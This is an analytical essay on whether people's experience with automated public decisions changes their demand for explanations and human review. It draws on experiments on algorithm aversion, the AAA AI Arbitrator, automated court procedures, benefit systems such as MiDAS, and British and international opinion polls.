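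## Does dealing with machine decisions change people's minds?

Requests for human review could fall without people changing their minds. Researchers can measure changes of mind more directly by randomly assigning people a machine or human decision and comparing their views afterwards. In the most relevant experiment, American workers were less satisfied when an algorithm assigned their work than when a human did, but the experience did not change their views on algorithms in government. Experiments in which people use software repeatedly have had mixed results, and almost all of them involve people who use a machine's advice, whereas claimants are subject to its decisions.

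### Three predictions

Technology experts often argue that resistance to a system that works will fade as people get used to it. On this view, if BOSCO, the Spanish program for electricity discounts, approved one widow and refused another, both would become more comfortable with automated decisions simply from having had one.

A rival prediction is that the widow who is approved will become more favourable to automated decisions and the one who is refused will become more hostile, much as some voters judge a government's handling of the economy by their own finances.

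A widow may also be delighted or furious with BOSCO and still draw no conclusion about whether software should decide parole or visas. Political scientists have found that people often keep personal experiences separate from their political opinions unless the media or politicians connect the two.

If familiarity alone reduces objections, a government can wait for them to fade. If the results people get matter, a program's popularity will depend partly on how often it approves requests, and an inaccurate program that approves nearly everybody could win more support than an accurate one that refuses many. If experience with one kind of decision doesn't carry over to another, we may learn little from years of automated parking permit decisions about whether people would accept an automated judge.

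### An algorithm as the boss

Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv tested these predictions in an experiment in the *British Journal of Political Science*, which King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) summarises. The plan they registered before collecting data, *The Evolving Politics of using AI-based Algorithms in Public Policy* (2023), included hypotheses that familiarity or good and bad results would change people's views, but none that experience would make no difference.

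In February 2023 Margalit and Raviv paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, 80 cents to complete a survey. It included questions about whether they supported using a predictive algorithm instead of a human for various public decisions, mixed with unrelated questions. At the end, the workers could apply for one of two further jobs. One was cataloguing short texts for 1 dollar. The other was rating the tone of comments for 3 dollars, and was advertised as suiting competent people who could see "the bigger picture".

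Three days later, the workers learned through a link which job they had and whether an algorithm or a named member of the company's staff had chosen them for it. Those who got the worse job read that the decision-maker had looked at their earlier answers and found them less suitable for the better one. In fact, the researchers had assigned both the job and the decision-maker at random, and the two jobs were the same work with different labels and pay.

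More than a third of the workers chose to comment on the decision, and most of them had been given the worse job. One wrote, "An algorithm doesn't know me personally and can't determine how I will perform." But workers with a human boss made much the same complaint. One wrote, "Danielle has no idea who I am or what I can do."

Four to seven days after the job, the workers received another survey from what looked like a different employer. It asked again about algorithms replacing humans in eight public decisions, including parole, food stamps, immigrant visas, restraining orders and police patrols. The researchers combined the answers into one score. Of the 2,375 workers they had invited to do the paid job, 1,502 completed this survey.

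Most workers had noticed who their boss was:

| What workers said about who assigned their job | Assigned by the algorithm | Assigned by a human |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm did | 73% | 10% |
| A member of staff did | 5% | 79% |

Having an algorithm as a boss made almost no difference to workers' views on public decisions. The estimated effect on the combined score was between 0.001 and 0.010, depending on the analysis, and none of the estimates was statistically significant. The largest estimate's margin of error runs from about −0.005 to 0.025. It made no detectable difference whether the algorithm had given the worker the better or the worse job, or whether the researchers asked straight after the work or days later. The estimated effect on workers who had correctly noticed the algorithm was also too small to distinguish from zero.

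Workers whose job came from the algorithm were less satisfied with the job and put less effort into it. They also seemed to rate the comments less accurately, though that evidence is weaker. The workers seem to have disliked having an algorithm decide about them, but they did not conclude that the government should use algorithms less. This fits the prediction that experience doesn't carry over.

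### Reading about AI changed more

The job contained another experiment. Each worker rated eight expert comments about either AI or the future of fashion. Some workers saw mostly positive comments and others saw mostly negative ones, with one comment in the opposite tone to check that they were paying attention.

Workers who read mostly positive comments about AI scored 0.043 to 0.045 higher on support for algorithms in public decisions than those who read about fashion. That difference is well outside the margin of error for the effect of having an algorithmic boss, so the experiment could have detected an effect of personal experience as large as that of reading. Support for using an algorithm to decide where to increase enforcement against illegal building rose by 12 percentage points among people who read about AI's benefits and fell by 8 points among those who read about its risks.

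Sceptics became more favourable after reading about the benefits of AI in government, and supporters became less favourable after reading about the risks. Margalit and Raviv suggest that opinions may be this flexible because the issue has not yet become partisan. Republicans and Democrats in their sample held similar views.

The effects were strongest for allocating resources, such as food stamps and places for homeless shelters. They were weak for decisions that punish individuals, including parole and restraining orders, where support for algorithms was already lowest. Good publicity may therefore help a benefits program more than a court that wants to automate bail.

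Among workers who read positive comments, 26 per cent found the one about AI's accuracy the most persuasive. Only 6 or 7 per cent chose either of the comments about humans being moody, tired or inconsistent. Among those who read negative comments, 25.5 per cent chose the one about discrimination and 23 per cent the one about using data on groups to decide about individuals. That second concern is close to the philosophers' argument for individual justice, so some people outside philosophy evidently share it.

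### What one encounter leaves open

A worker who got the worse job lost 2 dollars and could find another job within minutes. A refused asylum seeker or a defendant in jail has far more reason to think about who decided and whether the system should exist. People may also need several encounters with algorithms before they see a pattern.

The algorithm also made a decision about hiring, while none of the eight public decisions concerned jobs. Margalit and Raviv point out that experience may carry over only to similar decisions, so a worker rejected by an algorithm might come to oppose algorithms in government recruitment without changing her mind about police patrols. Their survey could not detect such a change. They suggest studying people who have had an automated decision about a visa, permit or benefit.

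Only 15 per cent of the workers were familiar with ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released a few months earlier. Most of them, like Chen and colleagues' participants, therefore had little experience of chatbots. The researchers also excluded the busiest workers on the site, who might already have known a lot about such systems.

For courts and agencies, the survey's most important limitation is that it measured support for using an algorithm instead of a human, but not views on reasons, hybrid decisions or appeals. It would record no change in someone who opposed automated parole as much as before but cared more about getting reasons, perhaps because she had just received a refusal that explained nothing useful.

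### Seeing the machine make mistakes

Long before this experiment, psychologists had studied how people react to watching algorithms work. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that watching an algorithm make predictions can cause "algorithm aversion", a preference for human judgment over an algorithm that does as well or better.

In their first experiment, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers, predicting how well real students would do. Some first saw 15 predictions by a statistical model along with the true results, some made 15 predictions themselves and saw how they did, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their cash bonus would depend on the model's predictions or their own for ten more students.

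People's average error was about 15 per cent larger than the model's. Yet those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than those who had not. Their confidence in it averaged about 2.5 or 2.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.0 or more among the others. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves.

Over five experiments, 741 people saw both the model and a human perform, and 83 per cent of them saw the model do better. Even those who did were usually less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform. The same happened when participants chose between the model and another person's predictions, which is closer to a claimant's position than choosing between the model and oneself.

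Part of the loss of confidence was reasonable, because people's initial expectations were far too high. In a task to rank the 50 American states by number of air passengers, people with no experience of the model expected it to get 30 ranks exactly right, but it got 6. Those who had seen it work expected about 15, so experience had made them more realistic. But they were wrong to hold the model's errors against it while forgiving a human's larger ones.

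This suggests refining the prediction that results matter, because people may judge results against their expectations. An algorithm that performs well by any sensible comparison can still be a bad experience for someone who expected perfection, so an agency that advertises its software as highly accurate may be setting claimants up for disappointment.

### Keeping some control

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, looked for a way to make people more willing to use an imperfect model. Participants predicted students' percentile ranks in a maths test. When they had to choose between the model's unaltered estimates and their own, 32 per cent chose the model, compared with 76 per cent when they could adjust each of its estimates by up to 10 percentiles.

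The amount of control hardly mattered. In a later experiment, 47 per cent of people chose the model when they could not adjust it, compared with 68 per cent when they could adjust it by 2 places out of 100 and 71 per cent when they could adjust it by either 5 or 10. Even 2 places of control made people considerably more accepting, as did a brief look by a judge.

Their fourth experiment tested whether this still holds after experience. The 818 participants first made ten predictions, either with the model's estimates fixed or with some freedom to change them. They then learned how far off the estimates had been and chose a method for ten more predictions.

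Satisfaction fell after this feedback only among people who had been unable to change the model's estimates. Thirty per cent of those who had been able to adjust the model chose to rely on it completely in the next round, compared with 12 per cent of those who had not. So having control at first made some people more willing to give it up. But the option that let people make changes was still the most popular choice for the second round, whatever their first round had been like.

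This is the closest these experiments come to showing whether people still want a human check after experience, but it isn't very close, because the participants wanted to keep their own judgment, not an official's. When Sele and Chugunova's participants in Zurich chose between an algorithm's estimates and another person's, the option to make changes mattered much less. A refused widow can't adjust BOSCO's result herself and can only ask for another person to look at it, so the Zurich choice is probably closer to hers.

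### Does the aversion fade?

Longer experiments have found changes in different directions. In Freisinger, Unfried and Schneider (2022), *The adoption of algorithmic decision-making agents over time*, 474 people invested experimental money in crowdfunding projects for seven rounds, with feedback after each. Each time, they could decide for themselves or hand the choice to an AI system. More people used the AI as the rounds went on. Groups were given different inducements to use it, such as learning that other people had done well with it, and these had less effect over time. Freisinger and colleagues conclude that aversion to the AI is temporary.

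Chacon, Kausel and Reyes (2022), in *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use*, studied 401 people who made financial predictions for 18 days during their normal lives, with advice from a human or an algorithm. When the advice was inaccurate, people used the algorithm's less than the human's. This difference followed a logarithmic curve, which changes quickly at first and then more slowly. Such a curve changes as much between the first and second days as between the ninth and eighteenth.

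Chacon and colleagues attribute this to first impressions, which they think determine how much people use the algorithm's advice from then on, with little change afterward. People may have stopped losing trust without regaining what they had lost. If that applies to public agencies, the worst time for a new system to make mistakes is its first few weeks, when mistakes are also most likely.

In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants set prices in a simulated market over repeated rounds. Between 45 and 86 per cent of them used an algorithm, depending on the version of the experiment and the stage. Use started high and then declined, especially when people had to hand over the decision instead of getting a recommendation, so here too having the final say mattered to people, even after they gained experience.

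More technical or demanding training doesn't necessarily help either. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. The cadets were less likely to accept wrong advice from an algorithm, but they rejected correct advice 44.4 per cent of the time, about as often as the public (45.1 per cent). This comparison can't isolate the effect of training, because cadets differ from the public in many other ways.

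Professionals' trust in an AI can grow over time even when they know it is imperfect, as it did among logistics experts in a field study cited by *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026). The paper also cites research on people making repeated legal decisions with an AI's help, whose trust depended on its accuracy, the type of explanation and when it made mistakes.

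### Learning needs the right answer

One reason for the disagreement may be how much people can learn from each round. The investors in Freisinger and colleagues' experiment got feedback every time, as did the people who watched the business school model, but most people who deal with AI outside a laboratory do not.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested this in four experiments in which people had repeated conversations with an AI adviser. Participants learned to rely more on good advisers than on bad ones only if somebody told them the right answers. Without those answers, an AI that had always been wrong was as persuasive as one that had always been right. According to *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), Lu and Yin similarly showed that people who get little feedback fall back on rules of thumb, which can lead them to rely on an AI too much or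 too little.

Claimants are often in that position. A widow refused by BOSCO would find out whether the refusal was correct only if she appealed and won, or if an organization like Civio explained the rules to her. People who are approved learn even less, since few will check whether they were entitled to the money. Ten years of automated decisions might therefore get people used to the software without teaching them how accurate it is.

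Australians who got a Robodebt notice could compare it with their payslips and see that the income figure was wrong. An experience like that is more informative than most of those in the laboratory, but people mainly have it when the machine has made an obvious mistake. People who are correctly refused a benefit often go on believing they were entitled to it, so they don't recognise that the decision was right. If claimants do learn from experience, they will probably learn more about a system's failures than its successes.

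This also complicates Chen and colleagues' prediction that proof of accuracy would shrink the fairness gap. Personal experience rarely provides that proof, so it would have to come from published tests. The American workers' response to a comment about accuracy suggests people would take some notice of such tests, at least for decisions about resources.

### Using AI and being judged by it

People may have far more contact with AI as a tool than as a decision-maker, and using a tool does seem to make them more comfortable with it. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, asked 1,041 working-age people in the UK to do three writing and reading tasks in July 2023. A random half were encouraged to use ChatGPT and the others were told to do without it. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether they agreed with several statements about AI:

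| Share who agreed | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 62% | 71% |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 49% | 56% |
| The government should limit some forms of AI | 67% | 58% |
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 49% | 39% |

One session with a chatbot shifted attitudes by 8 to 10 percentage points. All the participants already had ChatGPT accounts, although 23 per cent said they never used them, so the effect might be larger or smaller among people who had avoided AI altogether. The researchers asked their questions straight after the tasks, and the effect may have faded within days.

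The result fits the predictions about familiarity and good experiences equally well, because most users found ChatGPT helpful. To separate the two, the experiment would have had to give some people an unhelpful chatbot. It also can't show how people feel about AI that makes decisions about them. Someone who likes how ChatGPT tidied up her email may still object to a program that refuses her a visa.

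The ChatGPT users also became more supportive of government-funded training for workers and placed themselves about a third of a point further left on an eleven-point political scale. Haslberger and colleagues think that people who expected to gain from AI became more concerned about those who might lose. Liking the technology more did not make people want less protection from its effects. Similarly, a claimant might come to like the software that makes automated decisions and still want a right of appeal.

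### Three demands that could change separately

Three different things might fall as people gain experience: dislike of machine decisions, the wish for reasons, and the wish for human review. These experiments measured the first much better than the other two:

| What could fall | What the experiments measured | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike of machine decisions | Satisfaction, confidence, willingness to use an algorithm, support for algorithms in government | Rose, fell or stayed the same, depending on the experiment |
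| Wish for reasons | Nothing direct | Unknown |
| Wish for human review | Only the wish to adjust an algorithm's answer oneself | Adjustable option remained the most popular after use |

Even the evidence on dislike comes mostly from people choosing whether to use a forecast. Some research covers people who receive repeated decisions. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a paper on designing such experiments, cites a study of how fair people find an AI system that repeatedly makes decisions about them and whether they keep dealing with it. These people are closer to a claimant's position, but finding a system fair or continuing to deal with it is different from wanting reasons or a human reviewer.

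The three could easily move in different directions. Someone who has had several automated decisions may no longer mind that a program made them, but she may want reasons more than she did at first because she has learned that the program sometimes uses an old address or the wrong income. Someone else may stop reading the reasons because the letters never contain anything useful, and this would look like falling demand in any count of how many people open the letters.

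The wish for human review might be the slowest to change, because people can value it without expecting to use it, as they do insurance. In Wang and colleagues' study, job seekers wanted an appeal about as much when a hiring system made few mistakes as when it made many. If claimants think the same way, learning that the software is accurate would make them more relaxed about its decisions but barely change their wish for an appeal.

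An experiment could measure people's feelings about machine decisions, their demand for explanations and their demand for human review together. Researchers could have people make a series of small claims for real money, and randomly assign a program or a human to decide them. Only some participants would learn after each round whether the decision had been right. Before the first claim and after the tenth, all participants could say how they felt about the decision-maker and spend a few pence on a proper explanation or a human review. If dislike of the machine fell but spending did not, that would mean people had got used to the machine and still wanted the safeguards.

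## What has happened where machine rulings are routine?

Courts and agencies that use software on large numbers of cases publish figures on speed and cost, and sometimes on appeals. They very rarely ask people whether they still want reasons or a human reviewer once they are used to the system. Many of the best-known systems keep a human in charge of the result, or let people reach one by objecting, so they can't show how people would feel without a human involved. The best evidence of change over time comes from opinion polls. In Britain, people were more likely in 2024 than in 2022 to want laws on AI and a way to appeal its decisions, although far more of them had used it by then.

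### An AI that drafts the award

The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that runs private alternatives to court, launched an "AI Arbitrator" in November 2025. It handles two-party construction disputes using only documents. According to Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026), the association trained it on more than 1,500 annotated awards from past construction cases.

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) set out a procedure for hybrid decisions by an AI and a human arbitrator. Both sides have to agree to it, and the claimant pays 2,500 dollars. The two sides send in their arguments and evidence, the AI summarises them, and each side can comment on the summaries. The AI then drafts an award with brief reasons. A human arbitrator, picked by the AI from the association's list, can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing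 it.

The parties can check the summaries, a useful safeguard that BOSCO's applicants never had. A builder can see that the software has misread an invoice while there is still time to fix the error. But the association explains in *AI Arbitrator* that the parties see only the final award, not the draft or the AI's analysis of the main issues. They therefore can't tell whether the arbitrator rewrote the draft or signed it unchanged. She normally has to issue the award within five working days of the parties' comments. The parties also agree not to call her to testify in court about the case, so they would have little chance of finding out if her review were nominal.

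Objecting afterwards is also difficult. The parties have ten working days to request corrections, but only of clerical, typing or calculation errors, and would have to go to court to challenge the decision itself. Mondaq's *AI In Arbitration* describes *LaPaglia v. Valve Corp.*, in which a man who lost an ordinary arbitration accused the human arbitrator of handing the job to AI. The judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction without deciding whether that would have been improper. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian decision set aside an award for relying too much on AI. It also raises the question of how anyone could detect such reliance when the award contains no obvious inventions.

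Few people seem to have used the tool so far. According to *What Is the AI Arbitrator?* (2026), by the American law firm Quinn Emanuel, it had not produced any awards by March 2026, partly because both sides must consent. This is only weak evidence that people dislike it. If both sides use all the time the rules normally allow, a case without a counterclaim takes 40 working days, or eight weeks, before they comment on the summaries, so even cases that began in early January might not have finished by March. A company that expects to lose also has a reason to refuse a faster procedure, whether a person or a machine decides.

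The association now reports "early results" of cases finishing 20 to 25 per cent faster and costing at least 35 per cent less, but does not say how many cases there were. It had told Bloomberg Government, for *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, that cases could take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a cut of 40 to 50 per cent. It has published nothing on whether the losing side thought the procedure fair, which a study of acceptance would need.

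*Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports a survey in which arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it significantly more than those who don't. But the survey compares two groups at one time, so it can't show that anyone's trust grew. Lawyers who already trusted AI were probably the first to use it. The professionals surveyed also use AI as a tool for their own work, so their answers reveal little about clients whose cases an AI helps to decide.

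The association expects to extend the tool to consumer and employment disputes. Construction companies with lawyers can consider whether to opt in, but shoppers may have agreed in the small print when they bought the product, since the parties can consent before any dispute arises. Even thousands of consumer cases would therefore not show that consumers were happy with the system.

### Courts where the software prepares and people decide

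Estonia became famous for a robot judge that it never built. In 2019 the magazine Wired reported that the Ministry of Justice had asked Ott Velsberg, the government's chief data officer, to design one for small claims, and the World Economic Forum's *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019) spread the story. In *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022), the ministry called the Wired article misleading and denied that there had ever been such a project "or even an ambition".

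Estonia has a partly automated procedure for undisputed claims. A creditor applies for a payment order, and software tracks the deadlines and generates and sends the documents. When the ministry wrote its correction, court officials still ran the procedure, although the ministry hoped to automate it fully. About half of the country's civil cases go through the department that handles these orders. A debtor can object, which ends the simplified procedure and can lead to an ordinary case before a judge.

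Germany has a similar procedure, which its courts run largely by computer. The order includes a notice that the court has not checked whether the creditor is entitled to the money. The software therefore sends a demand that the debtor can dispute, without deciding who is right. This seems a sensible use of automation because most people who receive such an order probably do owe the money, and those who don't can stop it by returning a form. It works badly for someone who overlooks the letter or is afraid of courts. Neither country's experience shows whether people would accept a program that ruled on both sides' arguments.

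Judges in Frankfurt have tested a tool called Frauke on claims for delayed and cancelled flights. The city's local court receives more than 10,000 of these claims a year. The software picks out facts such as the flight number and the length of the delay, then suggests passages from earlier judgments. The judge decides the case and chooses the wording. Passengers might notice no difference, except perhaps a quicker answer.

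Appeal rates would be a poor measure of satisfaction with Frauke. EU law sets compensation at 250, 400 or 600 euros per passenger, and German law gives no automatic right of appeal over amounts that small, so almost every passenger who sued alone and lost would appear to accept the judgment. The court could learn more by asking passengers who won and lost, with and without Frauke, whether they thought the judge had considered their case. No such survey appears to exist.

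China has gone much further in putting courts online. Since 2017 it has opened internet courts in Hangzhou, Beijing and Guangzhou to handle disputes over online shopping, loans and copyright. Parties file and argue their cases through a website, and software helps produce documents, but human judges still make the rulings. In 2022 the Supreme People's Court instructed courts that AI could not replace judges and that people were free to decline its help.

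In a 2019 white paper, the same court reported that an online hearing took 45 minutes on average and that in 98 per cent of cases the parties accepted the first ruling without appealing. The acceptance rate may overstate approval. Chinese law makes judgments in small claims final, so some losing parties could not appeal, and others may have thought a minor dispute wasn't worth more of their time. The figure also covers the whole online procedure, so it can't show what litigants thought of the software's part in it.

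### Benefits, student aid and traffic fines

Nordic agencies come closer to fully automated decisions. Software decides most applications to Norway's state fund for student loans and grants, using facts such as enrolment and income that are mostly in public registers. Many students presumably want the money quickly and never think about who approved it. Their satisfaction is a reaction to being paid, so it would be more useful to know what refused students want, but the fund does not appear to have asked them the same questions over several years.

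AlgorithmWatch reported in 2019 that Sweden's public employment service had stopped using an automated system for deciding whether job seekers had met their duties and should lose benefits. Between 10 and 15 per cent of its decisions were probably wrong. This does not mean that most Swedes object to automation in general, but a government that counted only complaints could have thought the system worked.

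Speed and red-light cameras have triggered legal penalties for decades, longer than any of these other systems. The camera measures the speed or records the car crossing the line. In most countries an official checks the picture, the owner gets a notice in the post, and a driver who disputes it can go to a court or tribunal. Drivers thus get a specific reason, often with a photograph, and can have a person decide the dispute. Both safeguards have lasted, but this doesn't show that drivers still want them, because the law would have kept them either way.

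Traffic cameras have not won general acceptance over time. In 2011 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, surveyed drivers in 14 large cities with long-running red-light cameras. About two-thirds supported the cameras, but Houston's voters had chosen to remove theirs the year before. France installed its first automatic speed cameras in 2003. In January 2019, during the Yellow Vest protests, the interior minister said that people had damaged or disabled about 60 per cent of them. The cameras were still controversial after 15 years, though the protesters were also angry about fuel taxes, a lower speed limit and the government, so the damage was not simply a reaction to automated enforcement.

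A driver's view of speed cameras also depends on whether she thinks the limit is sensible and whether she believes the city put the camera there to raise money, so she may oppose cameras without doubting that hers measured her speed correctly. Surveys on cameras have mostly asked whether drivers like the fines. To learn whether people lose interest in human review, researchers would have to ask drivers separately, and repeatedly, about the right to contest a fine.

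### Why so few people appeal

A low appeal rate is the easiest evidence for an agency to collect, and it can mean that people accept the decisions. Most drivers who see a clear photograph of their own car running a red light have nothing to dispute. But people also don't appeal because they don't know they can, objecting costs too much, or they expect to lose.

Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used a program called MiDAS to detect unemployment benefit fraud, and for much of that time the program issued findings without an official's involvement. It sent questions to online accounts that many people no longer checked, and could treat ten days without an answer as grounds for a finding of fraud. When the state later reviewed more than 22,000 of these cases, it found no fraud in 93 per cent. Some people learned of the accusation only when the state took money from their wages or tax refunds,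 and by then the deadline for appealing could have passed.

Cost can deter people from appealing even when they know their rights. Councils in England halve many traffic and parking penalties for drivers who pay early. Suppose a driver faces a penalty of 70 pounds, or 35 pounds if she pays at once, and loses the discount if she takes the case to a tribunal. If she has a 40 per cent chance of winning, appealing will cost her 42 pounds on average, plus an evening collecting evidence. She does better to pay, although there is a substantial chance that the penalty is wrong. Even ignoring the time it takes, only drivers with a better than even chance of winning gain by appealing. France generally makes drivers pay a deposit before they can contest a camera fine.

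Resignation is harder to measure. Bismillah Bee proved her case in Telangana and was still refused, so a neighbour could reasonably decide not to appeal. That would lower the appeal rate, and the agency might then report that residents had grown more satisfied.

An agency can't tell how often a program makes mistakes from the share of appeals that succeed. If a program makes 1,000 refusals, 20 people appeal and 10 of them win, the program may have made only 10 mistakes, all of which were appealed. It may also have made 200, of which 190 were never appealed. The agency could distinguish the two cases by having officials recheck a random 100 of the refusals that nobody appealed. They would find no mistakes in the first case and about 19 in the second.

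This check would measure the program's accuracy but would not explain why people did not appeal. To learn that, the agency would have to contact some of them and ask whether they knew they could appeal, thought the refusal was right or had given up. Robodebt shows the risk of skipping both steps, because the tribunal's early rulings helped only the people who had appealed.

Appeal rates would be more informative if other conditions stayed the same. If an agency kept its letters, deadlines and fees unchanged for five years, rechecked a random sample of decisions every year, and found a steady error rate but fewer appeals, it would have some evidence that claimants wanted review less. They could still have become more discouraged, though. Even this comparison is hard to make because agencies tend to change the software, the form and the rules together.

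### Repeated polls

Polls avoid some of these problems because people can say they want an appeal without having to bring one. But most respondents are imagining an automated decision, since few know that they have had one.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, and The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, ran the most useful pair. The first *How do people feel about AI?* (2023) reports a survey of more than 4,000 British adults in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out. The Ada Lovelace Institute's second *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) covers 3,513 people in the UK in late 2024. Both asked people what, if anything, would make them more comfortable with the use of AI, and let them choose several answers. Here are two of those answers, along with concern about a use that resembles BOSCO:

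| | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and regulations would make me more comfortable | 62% | 72% |
| Being able to appeal to a human would make me more comfortable | 59% | 65% |
| Concerned about AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits | 44% | 59% |

Over those two years, demand for rules and for an appeal to a human rose along with use of AI. By late 2024, 40 per cent of people had used a large language model such as ChatGPT, which almost nobody could have done when the first survey began.

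The samples differed in composition, and the Ada Lovelace Institute advises caution in comparing them. With samples this large, chance alone would rarely move an answer by more than two or three points, so the rise in demand for laws is fairly convincing unless the change in the sample caused it. The rise in demand for appeals is smaller and less certain. People who are more worried may also tick more boxes, so the increases may partly reflect general unease. Still, there is no sign of the fall we would expect if familiarity with AI made people stop asking for safeguards.

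The surveys also can't show that using AI made people more demanding, because they did not follow the same individuals. Some of the new worry may have come from people who had never used a chatbot. Only 18 per cent of the 2024 sample had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for benefits, so most of the 59 per cent who were concerned can't have been reacting to a refusal of their own. They may have been reacting to news coverage, which would fit Margalit and Raviv's finding that reading about AI changed opinions more than working under an algorithm did.

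The second survey also asked people to weigh explanations against accuracy, after telling them that it may not always be possible to explain an AI's decision. Sixty-two per cent thought that an explanation should always accompany a decision, including 37 per cent who wanted humans to make the decisions and explain them. Only 8 per cent put accuracy first. The institute found little change since the first survey. Many respondents may have pictured an explanation as a plain statement of the rule they had failed to meet, which a program like BOSCO could give without losing accuracy.

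In both years, the most popular answer among people aged 55 and over was that humans should always decide and be able to explain themselves. Those aged 18 to 34 were most likely to want explanations sometimes, even if that made decisions somewhat less accurate. This slightly supports Huq's suggestion that the next generation may not share the wish for a human. But young people may become more insistent as they get older and have more to lose from a decision about a pension or a care home, and two surveys two years apart aren't enough to tell which is true.

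In the 2024 survey, 63 per cent of people were uncomfortable with AI making decisions that affect their lives. The figure was higher among people on lower incomes (68 per cent) and those with few digital skills (69 per cent). A government that relied on the average would underestimate the discomfort among people likely to claim its benefits.

International surveys show a similar combination of growing use and persistent worry. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and compared 17 of those countries with the same researchers' 2022 study. In those 17, people became less trusting and more worried as use increased. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that 66 per cent of people across all 47 countries now regularly and intentionally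 use AI, but about half don't feel they understand it or know when it is being used.

Demand for AI regulation barely changed. About 71 per cent of respondents thought it necessary in the 2022 study and 70 per cent in the later one, though the later study covered many more countries. These answers are about AI in general, and someone who wants the government to regulate deepfakes and chatbots may have no opinion on whether a human should review a parking fine. They are therefore weaker evidence about legal decisions than the answers to the British question on appeals.

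American polls on AI in courts asked different questions in 2024 and 2025, so the less favourable answers in 2025 do not show that opinion fell. In December 2024, for the National Center for State Courts' *State of the State Courts* (2024), pollsters told 1,000 registered voters that some courts were considering AI "to increase their efficiency" and asked about specific uses. Between 63 and 71 per cent favoured each use, and the most popular was putting legal jargon into plain language. Court News Ohio's *State Courts Top List of Trusted Government Institutions, Poll Finds* reports that in the 2025 poll, 51 per cent thought AI would do courts more harm than good, by causing mistakes and reducing trust, and 31 per cent thought it would help them work faster.

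A voter could consistently have given both answers, wanting a translated form but fearing mistakes in judgments. The first question was about practical help, and the second was about weighing efficiency against error. Neither was about whether software should decide a case or whether a litigant should be able to reach a human judge. The question about confidence in the state courts did stay the same, and the results were steady, at 61 per cent in 2023, 63 per cent in 2024 and 62 per cent in 2025.

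The 2024 poll compares respondents by experience on one question, whether they support using AI to simplify legal language. Support was 77 per cent among people who had represented themselves in court and 80 per cent among those who had been involved in a criminal case, against 71 per cent overall. The first two groups had experience of courts, not of machine rulings. They may have struggled with the paperwork and been willing to accept a clearer explanation of it from a computer.

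## If people stopped asking for these safeguards, should they be dropped?

In Britain, demand for an appeal to a human seems to have risen between 2022 and 2024, but it could still fall as more people grow up with automated decisions. If by 2040 hardly anybody who loses a benefit or gets a camera fine asks for reasons or for a human, a government could save money by dropping both safeguards and say it was only following public opinion. The strength of that argument depends on why people stopped asking. They might have learned that the software makes fewer mistakes than officials did, or they might have given up or never known anything else.

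### Accepting an institution and deserving acceptance

Political theorists say an institution has descriptive legitimacy if people believe it is entitled to its power, and normative legitimacy if its power is in fact justified. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), the sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" in the descriptive sense and traced people's belief to long tradition, faith in a particular ruler, or trust in the legality of the system. Fairness ratings, polls and appeal rates measure descriptive legitimacy. The 98 per cent acceptance rate that China reported for its internet courts therefore can't show that their rulings deserve acceptance.

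Descriptive legitimacy is still worth having. Weber thought that belief in a social order keeps people's behaviour more stable than habit or self-interest does, and Tyler later argued much the same about obedience to the law. But an agency can gain this legitimacy dishonestly, for example through human-washing.

People's beliefs also matter to normative legitimacy. The political theorist David Beetham argues that power is legitimate when people's own beliefs would justify it, which is different from their believing that it is legitimate. As far as anyone knows, most of the people BOSCO refused never complained, but presumably nearly all of them thought the ministry should follow its own rules. BOSCO did not apply one of those rules, so by Beetham's standard its refusals were not legitimate, however few people objected. On this view, what people think an agency owes them matters more than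 how content they are with a particular program.

Other theorists would disagree about a very accurate machine. Joseph Raz holds that an authority is justified if people act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by relying on their own judgment. That could support telling benefits officials to defer to software that applies the law better than they do. Philip Pettit holds that a state can impose a just order in an improper way and so lack legitimacy. Someone who agrees with Pettit could accept that every criminal sentence a machine gave was right and still object that no judge had imposed it.

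Averages can also hide people who have good reason to object. The philosopher Tommie Shelby points out that oppressed minorities often deny an institution's legitimacy because they correctly see the social order as unjust.

### How technology can change what people value

In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019), the American legal scholars Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman predict that automation will change what people want from courts. They distinguish equitable justice, in which a judge uses discretion and moral judgment to fit the decision to the case, from codified justice, which applies standard rules to everyone. Codified justice is older than AI, and their examples, as cited in a Jotwell review, include the US federal sentencing guidelines and the tables officials use to decide disability claims.

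Re and Solow-Niederman distinguish "Rule Updating", the usual picture in which lawmakers adjust the rules after a new technology arrives, from "Value Updating", in which the technology also changes the values by which people judge the rules. Software is cheap and consistent, and the companies selling it have an interest in drawing attention to the prejudices of human judges. As people become more sceptical of judges and more impressed by uniformity, courts buy more software, and things it can't easily measure, such as remorse, start to count for less.

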